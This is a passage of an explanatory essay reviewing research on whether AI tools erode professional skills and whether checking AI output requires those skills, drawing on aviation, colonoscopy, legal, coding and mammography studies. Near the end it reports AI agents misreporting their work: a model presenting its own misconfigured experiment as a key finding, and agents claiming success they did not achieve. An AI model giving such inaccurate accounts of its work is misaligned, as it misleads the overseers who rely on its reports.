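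Law students also seem to have benefited. Four professors at the University of Minnesota gave about 100 second- and third-year students a legal project in stages. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that using AI early on could help them even in later stages done without it. But the later stages belonged to the same project, so the students may have carried over a good analysis of one case, as the Argentine participants could have. The comparison group also used AI, though only as a final editor, according to Midwest Frontier AI, a website that reviewed the study.

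These students were new to practising law but not to arguing. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the four professors, says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that people need the habits lawyers learn, such as asking for counterarguments, to use AI well. If so, beginners might learn from an AI tool by questioning it, even if they lack the experience to spot its mistakes immediately.

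A larger trial could test these explanations by giving every junior the same AI tool and randomly assigning them to three groups. One group would get quick corrections from a senior colleague, another would be paid for finding errors, and the third would get neither. If only the corrections improved juniors' later work without AI, missing knowledge or feedback would be the more likely obstacle. If the payments worked equally well, the juniors probably already knew enough but had no reason to use what they knew.

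## Losing a skill one already has

Senior lawyers who had used Google's patent-drafting tool for three months did better when working without it than senior lawyers who had never had it. But experienced people have the most skill to lose. Pilots and doctors who worked with automation have shown signs of losing some of their skill, although it's hard to show that someone has become worse without knowing how good they were before.

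### How skills fade without practice

People get worse at most things they stop doing. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 results from studies in which people learned a skill, stopped using it and took a test later. The loss grew from almost nothing right after training to about 1.4 standard deviations (SD) after more than a year. Tatel and Ackerman (2025), in *Procedural skill retention and decay*, pooled 1,344 results for skills that involve movement and found a somewhat slower decline. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 SD a month, or roughly 1 SD in a year. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months.

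Arthur and colleagues also found that cognitive skills, such as solving problems and making decisions, faded more than physical ones. This finding applies only to unrehearsed skills, because the analysis left out studies in which people rehearsed in their heads. In theory, such rehearsal could make cognitive skills last longer than physical ones.

These averages probably overstate how fast a professional would decline. Most of the results in the older analysis came from laboratories, where people typically train to a set standard and then stop. Practice beyond that standard slows the loss of skill, and someone with twenty years in a job has had a lot of that practice. A professional who uses AI also keeps working, and may still do parts of the job unaided.

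### Why AI users might not notice

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, argue that people can fall out of practice at part of a task while still doing the task every day. A surgeon may operate as often as before but leave an AI assistant to identify the anatomy. Macnamara and colleagues expect AI assistants to cause more skill decay than ordinary automation, such as an autopilot, which follows fixed rules. AI assistants take over more of the judgement, which is the kind of skill that fades fastest without use.

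They also think users may not notice the loss. Someone who hasn't played the piano for five years knows they are out of practice, but the surgeon's operations keep going well, so she has no obvious reason to wonder how well she would operate without the assistant.

The argument is plausible, but when Macnamara and colleagues made it, they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. They were extrapolating from older automation and from people who had stopped practising altogether. The argument gets some support from the Turkish pupils who didn't realise that an unrestricted chatbot had lowered their exam results, but they were learners, and experts may judge themselves better. The argument is also weaker for people who regularly work without the tool, since doing so reminds them what they can do alone.

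### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, so aviation has the longest record of its effects on skill. In a 1971 study of how pilots forget, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The trainees could still handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position.

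In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) describe that experiment and then ask whether automation has a similar effect on pilots who fly all the time. They put 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away different systems in turn. A second pilot carried out instructions but gave no advice.

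The pilots could still fly by hand. On the arrival, without the autopilot or the flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make), they missed 1 of 48 assigned courses, 7 of 48 speeds and 5 of 48 altitudes. With the autopilot on, they missed no courses, 4 speeds and 1 altitude, and chance could explain the differences. Only two of the sixteen pilots said they ever practised with both systems off. Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like tying shoes or riding a bike, and tend to stay once people have learned them well.

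Navigation went much worse. A flight computer normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new stage of the route. Without it, the pilots had to use older radio beacons and paper charts. Fifteen could tune the equipment, but only one got through the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. They mostly remembered how to work the equipment but lost track of where they were and what they had to do next.

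The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the warnings. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong. But five didn't check the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off.

However, Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, with no earlier scores and no comparison group that had flown for years without automation, so they couldn't measure a decline. The evidence of a real loss is strongest for navigation, because all 16 pilots had trained extensively with radio beacons and none still practised with them. It is weaker for the instrument failures, because pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling readings did no better than the others. Some may never have learned to diagnose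 unfamiliar faults.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that following along while the computer navigates helps preserve the skill. But the study had only 16 pilots, and less attentive people may simply make more mistakes.

Even hand-flying skills may not last as well as these results suggest. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand without a flight director. Long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. Long-haul crews rely heavily on automation but also make only a few flights a month, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from automation.

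American rules limit how long pilots can go without practice. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but only six months before losing permission to fly on instruments. These limits address pilots who stop flying, but airline pilots fly constantly with the automation on. Macnamara and colleagues report that, after a rise in near misses and other signs of decline, the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended, but did not require, that pilots use their manual skills for part of most flights.

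Many airlines also let pilots switch systems off for practice, and eleven of Casner's sixteen pilots sometimes turned off the autopilot while keeping the flight director on. Casner and colleagues think this is probably not enough to keep pilots good at reading their instruments. Flying this way also gives pilots little practice at navigating or finding faults, which were their weaker skills. The researchers recommend practising those skills separately, perhaps on a computer-based simulator.

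### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence on AI and skill loss comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. It was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors kept working both with and without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years' experience.

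The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the AI system arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after it arrived, when the doctors were still getting used to it. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the whole fall, about one patient in 17 had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier.

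The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. They were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference. A bigger concern is that Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and the reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of the patients. Patients from the waiting list could have differed in ways other than age and sex.

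The results with AI also make it more likely that the later patients differed from the earlier ones. In an earlier trial, the same system raised detection by about 20%. If neither the patients nor the doctors had changed, the Polish doctors should have found adenomas in about 34% of patients with AI (28.4 × 1.2). They found them in 25.3%, which was below their 28.4% rate before they had AI. Fewer adenomas among the later patients would lower detection both with and without AI. But detection would also fall in both cases if the doctors had become less attentive whether the AI was on or off, so these results don't settle the question.

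A heavier workload could have had the same effect. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, a conference poster from Montreal, found that doctors working without AI detected adenomas about as often in their fourth to seventh procedures of the day as in their first three, which is some evidence against tiredness. But those in Poland may have hurried, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

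Part of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two centres with the highest rates before AI had the largest falls. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They still did 648 examinations without AI in those three months, only about 18% fewer than before. Research on disuse gives little reason to expect such a small reduction in practice to cause a large loss of skill in people with decades of experience. A change in attention seems more likely. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused. They cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and a study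 of breast scans in which readers found fewer cancers when they merely expected AI support.

In a letter about the study, Davy van de Sande, Stefan Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be moving their effort to other parts of the examination, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They don't think this is necessarily harmful, but they recommend regularly working with the AI off, much as pilots practise flying by hand. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their own work "hypothesis-generating" and say better studies must establish whether the effect is real.

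### Later studies found no decline

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The doctors' detection rates without AI didn't fall, and those who had started with high rates seem to have improved. Over three years, however, doctors could have improved for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

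Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, question how reassuring the Japanese results are. Doctors there found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without AI and 0.7% with it, and Henry and East think the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese group notes that the comparison is between 31 cancers and 16, and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across. Doctors are unlikely to miss many growths that large, so the two groups of patients probably differed despite attempts to match them.

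A more direct test in Norway followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 mm or more, so the Norwegian and Polish percentages are not directly comparable.

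| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (on days with the AI off) |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. This just excludes a fall as large as the Polish one, but not a smaller fall that would still matter to patients.

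Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so a temporary effect might have worn off for them. That would fit a change in attention better than a loss of skill. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the tool. It didn't raise their detection rate while they had it, and Pedersen and colleagues think some may have been reluctant to use it.

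### Fear of losing skills

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in a survey of American health-care workers, published in June 2026, said they worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The survey shows that the concern is common, but it doesn't show that their skills have declined. Some may worry because they read about the Polish study. If Macnamara and colleagues are right that people don't notice the decline, surveys could also miss it among those who feel confident.

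According to the subtitle of Lenharo's article, AI degrades the abilities of software engineers as well as physicians. But the article's evidence about engineers is the Trio experiment, which tested how much programmers learned about a new library, not whether they became worse at programming. Good measurements of working programmers or radiologists before and after they adopt AI are hard to find.

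Lenharo also describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system that did not involve AI for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This case is closer to what people fear about AI, because the accountants had not done those tasks themselves for years, whereas the Polish doctors did about half of their examinations without AI.

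### What would count as proof

To prove that AI caused people to lose a skill, a study would need both a test of their unaided performance before they started using AI and a comparison group that kept working without it. None of the main studies of experienced professionals has both.

| Study | Tested without the tool beforehand | Comparison group without the tool | Result without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
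| Casner and colleagues, pilots | No | No | Weak navigation and fault-finding |
| Budzyń and colleagues, doctors | Yes | No | Lower detection |
| Okumura and colleagues, doctors | Yes | No | No decline |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | Yes | No | No significant change |
| Autor and colleagues, senior lawyers | No | Yes, assigned at random | Better corrections to a draft |

Even large studies can include a comparison group. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of American veterans' hospitals in which adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 sites that got AI and fell slightly at 97 that didn't. But the study measured what doctors found when AI was available, so it can't show whether they had become better or worse at detecting adenomas without it.

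Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in a random order. A lasting loss of skill would carry over from one period to the next, so it would help if some centres waited a year before getting the tool. Doctors at every centre could also look for growths in the same recorded examinations at the start and end of that year, so that a change in patients couldn't explain a difference in their results. Recordings can't test how well a doctor moves the camera, so the trial would still need real examinations. Researchers could then take the AI away for a month and keep testing to see how quickly any fall in detection wore off.

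## Whether a missing skill matters while the tool is available

The experiments that found missing or lost skills all tested people without the tool. In ordinary work, people may always have it. Junior B, in the example at the start, needs 9.5 hours to do a task alone, but if B never has to work alone, the missing skill may not matter.

The argument that B is missing nothing has three premises:

1. The tool will be there whenever the task comes up.
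2. A person with the tool does at least as well as a skilled person without it.
3. The skill has no other use.

In *No, AI won't deskill students*, the blogger carlolc argues that students no longer need a skill if AI is good at the task. If AI is bad at the task, students who rely on it get low marks, which gives them a reason to learn the skill. The blogger admits that some students may discover too late that they still need a skill, and mostly blames marking that lets empty work pass.

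That problem may be common outside universities too. GPT-4 made the consultants' recommendations on the brand case more coherent but less often correct, so a manager who judged the recommendations by their coherence would have given the consultants no reason to learn.

Historical examples support the argument better. The philosopher Appiah, in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, mentions Morse code, scrubbing laundry by hand and the repairs that Model T owners had to know. Autor (2024) adds typesetting and spell-checking, which once earned people a substantial premium. Some of these skills disappeared because the task did, as Morse code did when telegraph lines closed. Laundry and spelling are closer precedents for AI, because people still want clean clothes and correct spelling but leave most of the work to machines.

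### What happened with calculators

The usual precedent is the calculator. Hembree and Dessart pooled 79 studies of calculators in mathematics lessons in 1986, and Ellington pooled 54 in 2003. The table gives their average effects in standard deviations, from EEF's *Maths Evidence Review*. (The EEF, or Education Endowment Foundation, is an English charity.)

| Effect of using calculators in lessons | Hembree and Dessart | Ellington |
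|---|---|---|
| Calculation, tested without calculators | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| Calculation, tested with calculators | +0.64 | +0.41 |
| Problem solving | +0.20 (most grades) | +0.22 |

Pupils who had used calculators in lessons did much better than others on tests that allowed calculators, and about as well or slightly better on tests that didn't. By contrast, the unrestricted chatbot in the Turkish school lowered exam scores.

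However, these studies can't show that losing arithmetic is harmless, because the pupils were still learning to calculate by hand. Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, attributes the gains to calculators used alongside traditional teaching. The gains are good evidence for letting people use a tool while they learn a skill, but not for letting the tool replace it.

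The exception was Grade 4, when pupils are nine or ten. Hembree and Dessart found that calculators lowered these pupils' scores by 0.15 SD, although only seven studies covered this. International test results from 2007 show a similar pattern. Ten-year-olds scored lower in countries that let them use calculators freely than in countries with restrictions or bans, while 14-year-olds scored higher in countries with free use than in those with a ban. Countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself.

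A project in English primary schools suggests that how pupils are taught matters more than whether they have calculators. The schools gave pupils calculators throughout and also taught them mental methods, such as breaking numbers into parts. The pupils became more fluent at arithmetic than a comparison group and used calculators less often. The Education Endowment Foundation recommends that primary pupils use calculators regularly but not every day, and that secondary pupils have them more often.

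Jamaal Young later combined thirty years of meta-analyses and found that technology raised mathematics achievement most when it did computations for students, according to NCM's *A thirty-year look at studies on computer-assisted math*. But few calculator studies tested pupils again months later. In *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, Ellington (2000) found too little data to draw conclusions about retention or to analyse transfer.

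### Whether the tool can be part of the person's competence

Some philosophers would deny that B lacks the skill. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a tool can be part of someone's thinking. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. To visit a museum, Otto looks up its address, while a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers say the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he too believes the museum is on 53rd Street, even before he looks.

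They also discuss the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds with a button and about 1,000 mentally, and players often press the button to work out whether a shape fits. If the button is part of how players think, testing them without it measures only part of the system, as testing Inga without part of her brain would.

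Clark and Chalmers answer the objection that real abilities are portable and tools are not by arguing that reliable access is enough, since brains also fail temporarily when people sleep or drink. But they concede that Otto's notebook might pose a problem if it were often unavailable when he needed it. Their view therefore depends on the premise that the tool will be available, so it can't replace that premise.

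A chatbot also differs from Otto's notebook in where its information comes from. Otto trusts his notebook automatically, and he put the information there because he had accepted it. Clark and Chalmers count both facts among the features that make his case clear, though they are less sure about the second. A chatbot produces answers its user has never seen, and anyone who trusts them automatically will accept the wrong ones too. A person and a chatbot can also be very capable together even if the person contributes almost nothing. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts* (Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias, 2025) applies the idea of extended cognition to generative AI and warns that the technology may make students less mentally active.

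### Outages, prices and rules

Short outages, like those of the support agents' AI tool, probably do little harm. How often a tool fails matters less than how much warning people get and how long they need to learn to manage without it. Staff who get a year's notice that a tool is shutting down can learn a skill that takes two months. An emergency leaves no time to learn, which is why carlolc makes an exception for jobs like surgery and flying, where a few people need to have the skill already.

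A tool can also stay available but cost more. Suppose Junior A, who takes 6 hours alone, would take 4 hours with the tool, as B does. The tool then saves 2 hours per task for A and 5.5 for B. If an hour of their time costs $50, their employer would pay up to $100 per task to keep the tool for A and up to $275 to keep it for B. Competition between sellers may keep the price far below both amounts. If it doesn't, an employer with only B could be charged much more than one with only A.

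Rules can prevent people from using a tool that works. The Turkish pupils had to take their exam without laptops, and a client might refuse to let a law firm put confidential documents into another company's model.

Sometimes the tool is available but can't solve the problem. In a comment on *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, a reader describes young programmers who relied on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and got stuck when they reached bugs it couldn't fix. This is one person's impression of an old model, and newer models would fix many of those bugs.

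### Skilled people can use the tool too

The premise about performance makes the wrong comparison, because if the tool is always available, skilled people can use it too. B therefore loses nothing only if unskilled people with the tool do as well as skilled people with the tool, which is harder than matching skilled people who work without it.

If education is a fair proxy for skill, the original premise was true in the Argentine experiment. But the stricter version was not quite true, because the more educated people kept a small lead when both groups had AI.

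Appiah describes research in which people and an AI tool sorted pictures of similar birds and looked for fake hotel reviews. People were better than the AI at sorting the birds, and people working with the AI did better than either alone. The AI was better at spotting fake reviews, and people made its results worse by overruling it too much. Skill at recognising birds was therefore still useful with the AI, while people checking reviews would have done better to accept its answers.

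Even the original premise was false in the consultants' brand case, but it becomes true of more tasks as models improve. Skill might still matter for checking the output, which is a separate question.

### Other uses of a skill

People need some skills to learn others. LD OnLine, a website about learning disabilities, cites research suggesting that children who can't quickly recall arithmetic facts may have serious trouble with long division and fractions.

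In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) expect people to lose skills they hand over completely, but think that basic abilities such as working memory and attention may be more resilient. Training on mental tasks mostly improves performance on those particular tasks and barely changes the underlying abilities, so they reason that a lack of practice may not change those abilities much either. They leave open whether decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, would do more harm.

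Skills also affect pay. Appiah retells Richard Sennett's study of a Boston bakery, where Greek men in the 1970s judged by sight and smell when the bread was done. By the 1990s, their successors tapped icons on a screen. The work was easier on the body and open to more people, but it paid less.

The new workers wouldn't necessarily have earned more by learning to bake, because their pay was lower as a result of the machine making that skill unnecessary. Similarly, if A and B both take 4 hours with the tool, their employer has little reason to pay A more. A's skill improves A's bargaining position only if some employer needs people who can work without the tool, or if A gets better results with it than B does. So workers can have good reason to fear that a tool will lower their pay, but no financial reason to keep the skill it replaces.

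The bakery workers also knew that they weren't really bakers any more, so more than pay is at stake. People can reasonably keep a skill because they enjoy it or because it's part of who they are, even if it has no practical use.

### Long division, navigation and diagnosis

Most adults can safely forget how to do long division on paper. Nearly everyone carries a phone with a calculator, a mistake rarely does harm before someone can check the answer, and an adult who knows their multiplication tables could relearn the method in an afternoon.

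Estimation is worth keeping. If someone dividing 4,842 by 6 types 60 instead of 6, the calculator shows 80.7. Anyone who estimates that 4,800 ÷ 6 is 800 will see that the answer is wrong. Kotsko complains in *Spare Capacity* that people without a feel for numbers can't make this "gut check" and so can't use a calculator responsibly. Children therefore still need arithmetic facts and a sense of size, even if the written method matters less.

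How much it matters to lose map-reading skills to satellite navigation depends on who is navigating. A driver who loses the signal can stop and ask the way, so forgetting how to read a map usually just causes a delay. *Mindware* mentions a study that found negative effects of habitual GPS use, which would be a further harm if they extend beyond finding the way. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that society may accept losing even the ability to drive in exchange for safety and convenience, but should not accept losing the ability to do science.

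A warship's crew can't stop to ask for directions, and an enemy may jam the GPS signal when they need it. The US Naval Academy brought back basic training in navigating by the stars for this reason. As Appiah points out, only a few people in a fleet may need to be good at it. If three officers each had an 80% chance of managing it, the chance that none could would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. But that assumes they fail independently, and people who trained together and never practised again may all be equally rusty. Their individual chances may also be much lower than 80%. Only one in 16 of Casner's airline pilots navigated without a significant error, and at that rate the chance that at least one of three officers could do it would be about 18%.

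Diagnosing a patient takes several skills: asking the right questions, examining the patient, choosing tests and weighing the possible causes. If an AI tool is better at listing rare diseases, doctors could stop memorising them. But if a doctor doesn't notice that a patient's eyes are slightly yellow, the tool may never get that information. These skills also take years to learn, so a doctor who lacks them can't acquire them in the minutes available to treat a patient who can't breathe.

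Losing some skill at one part of the work can be worthwhile if an AI tool does that part very well. Appiah cites pooled data in which AI raised detection of growths in colonoscopies by about 20%. If the AI was on for more than about half of examinations, a gain of that size would outweigh even the fall in unaided detection in the Polish study, a result that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls contested.

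A doctor who asks AI for help with one patient loses almost no skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, warns that each decision to delegate may be reasonable while many of them together erode the skill. Doctors and hospitals therefore need to judge the habit of delegating as well as each individual case.

### Which skills are worth keeping

Three questions can replace the original argument's premises. A skill is safe to drop if the answer to all three is yes.

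| Question | Long division on paper | Finding the way | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the tool failed, could people relearn the skill or find someone who has it before harm was done? | Yes | Yes for drivers, no for warships | Often no |
| Would unskilled people with the tool do as well as skilled people with it? | Yes, if they can estimate | Yes on most car journeys | Probably not |
| Can people learn everything else they need without it? | Probably, if they know arithmetic facts | Probably | No |

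Who should keep a skill depends on why its absence would matter. If the only problem is that the tool might fail, a few people can keep the skill and practise it regularly. If skilled people get better results with the tool, everyone who does that work should have the skill. If people need the skill to learn something else, they should acquire it at that stage, even if they later let it fade.

It's often uncertain whether a missing skill matters. carlolc thinks that people who want to preserve a skill should have to justify doing so. That's sensible for skills people can relearn in a week. But a hospital that wrongly stopped teaching diagnosis would need years to recover, so in such cases the people who want to drop the skill should have to justify dropping it.

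Keeping a skill also costs money. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a firm's AI tool fails one day a year. The firm loses $20,000 that day if nobody can work without the tool, and $5,000 if five people can. Giving five people 20 hours of practice a year at $50 an hour costs $5,000 and reduces the loss by $15,000. Giving all 50 employees the same practice would cost $50,000, which is more than the $20,000 the firm would lose with no practice at all.

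## Whether checking AI output requires the skill to produce it

A skill can matter even if the AI tool is always available, because someone may have to notice when its output is wrong. Supervision means checking, correcting and taking responsibility for work that an AI system has produced. The argument that delegation weakens supervision has four premises:

1. AI output contains errors that matter.
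2. People have to catch some of those errors.
3. Catching them takes skill in the domain.
4. People acquire that skill largely by doing the work they now delegate.

If all four premises are true, supervision gets worse as delegation spreads. The decline could be hard to see, since people who miss an error usually don't know they missed it. But the premises are much more plausible for some kinds of work than for others.

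### From control rooms to coding assistants

Bainbridge (1983) made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* about industrial plants where a computer controls the process while a human operator watches and takes over if something goes wrong. Designers often automate because they think operators are unreliable, then leave operators the tasks they couldn't automate. An operator who takes over needs more skill than usual, because the plant is already behaving strangely, but has had less practice than someone who runs it by hand every day.

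Bainbridge also described a problem that would take a generation to appear. People learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens, and they remember little of what they hear in a classroom without practice. The first people to monitor automated plants had run them by hand, so the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. Senior lawyers and programmers who check AI output today are in much the same position as those first operators.

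Monitoring is difficult even for skilled people. Bainbridge cites research showing that nobody can pay attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Managers sometimes made operators log the readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

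Bainbridge's paper is an argument with examples, not an experiment, and parts of it don't apply to most AI output. A plant operator may have seconds to respond, while a lawyer can spend an afternoon on a draft that doesn't change while she reads it. Someone supervising an AI agent that is changing a live database is in a situation closer to the plant operator's.

Shen and Tamkin apply similar reasoning to code. They chose the questions for their Trio quiz by asking what people need to oversee AI-written code. People need debugging skill to detect that code is wrong and work out why, reading skill to verify what it does before anyone uses it, and a grasp of the concepts to judge whether it uses the library as the library's designers intended. The programmers with the AI assistant scored lower on the quiz, especially on debugging. But none of them had to review AI code for the test, so we can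 only infer that they would have been worse at it.

Anthropic (2025) found the same concern among its own staff. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about working with its model, Claude. It describes a "paradox of supervision": using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes the coding skills that people may lose by using Claude too much. One employee worried less about being unable to work alone than about being unable to use AI safely, which is a reason to keep a skill even when a tool can do the task.

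Others at the company were less worried about losing their skills. One said theirs were definitely fading but could come back if they ever needed them. That may be true, but a reviewer who no longer notices errors has no obvious reason to start practising. Another said that worrying about getting rusty assumes coding will one day go back to how it was. But even if it never does, people may still need those skills to check the AI's work.

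The survey recorded what some employees thought and didn't measure whether they had become worse at supervising. The answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to respond. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work, so most were still checking a lot of it. But the amount to check was growing. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took in a session without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2.

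### How often the output is still wrong

AI output still contains important errors in a lot of professional work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI models on tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. The best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if a person had submitted it.

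One of the mistakes was in a small experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the conclusion would have been misled, but someone who had run such experiments before would probably have wondered why so many answers were missing.

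AI agents can also overstate their success. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Owen and Bye answer the question in their title with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

The premise is becoming less true of routine work. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and its staff now partly automate that step. But rarer errors aren't necessarily easier to manage. Bainbridge warned that operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Suppose a tool's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, while its reviewers go from catching 80% of errors to catching 10%. The share of work with an uncaught error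 then falls only from 2% to 0.9%. The work still improves, but by much less than the improvement in the tool suggests.

### Whether experts catch more errors

Overreliance means accepting wrong AI output when a check would have shown the error. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how overreliance varies with experience among 27 radiologists, who rated how suspicious breast scans looked on a standard scale. Each scan came with a rating presented as an AI system's. The researchers had chosen these ratings themselves and made 12 of the 40 in the main set wrong.

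| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right, but when the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but this is still good evidence that domain skill helps people catch errors. Skill isn't enough, though, because even the very experienced group was wrong on more than half of the scans with bad suggestions.

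These figures also show why a manager might undervalue the experts. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the experiment, the inexperienced radiologists would get about 62% of the scans right and the very experienced ones about 71%. If only 2% were wrong and everything else stayed the same, they would get about 79% and 82% right. The experts' advantage in average accuracy would shrink from about 10 percentage points to 3, although they would still catch more than twice as many of the AI's remaining errors. Whether that justifies paying for experts depends on how serious the errors are.

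The consultants who did worse on a misleading business case when they had GPT-4 also relied on it too much. The gap implies that at least 16% of those who would have been right alone were wrong with the tool, so they missed errors even though they could solve the case. Those who were also introduced to prompting did even worse, so learning to use a tool doesn't necessarily make people better at supervising it.

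A person can miss an error because they lack the skill to see it or don't look for it. Shen and Tamkin note that proposed remedies for overreliance mostly concern what people see when they make a decision, such as an explanation of the AI's answer. These remedies may help someone who could find the error but isn't trying, but they're less likely to help a junior lawyer who has never learned why one word in a patent claim is dangerous.

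A much larger but weaker source of evidence is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. A model rated how much the user in each session seemed to know about the task and judged whether the session had succeeded, with evidence such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When something went wrong, 4% of novices' sessions still succeeded, compared with 15% of experts'.

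The comparison is partly circular, because one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. It also measured whether sessions succeeded, not whether users caught errors. A program can pass its tests and still contain a security hole. One of Anthropic's security engineers described a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which someone without experience would probably have accepted.

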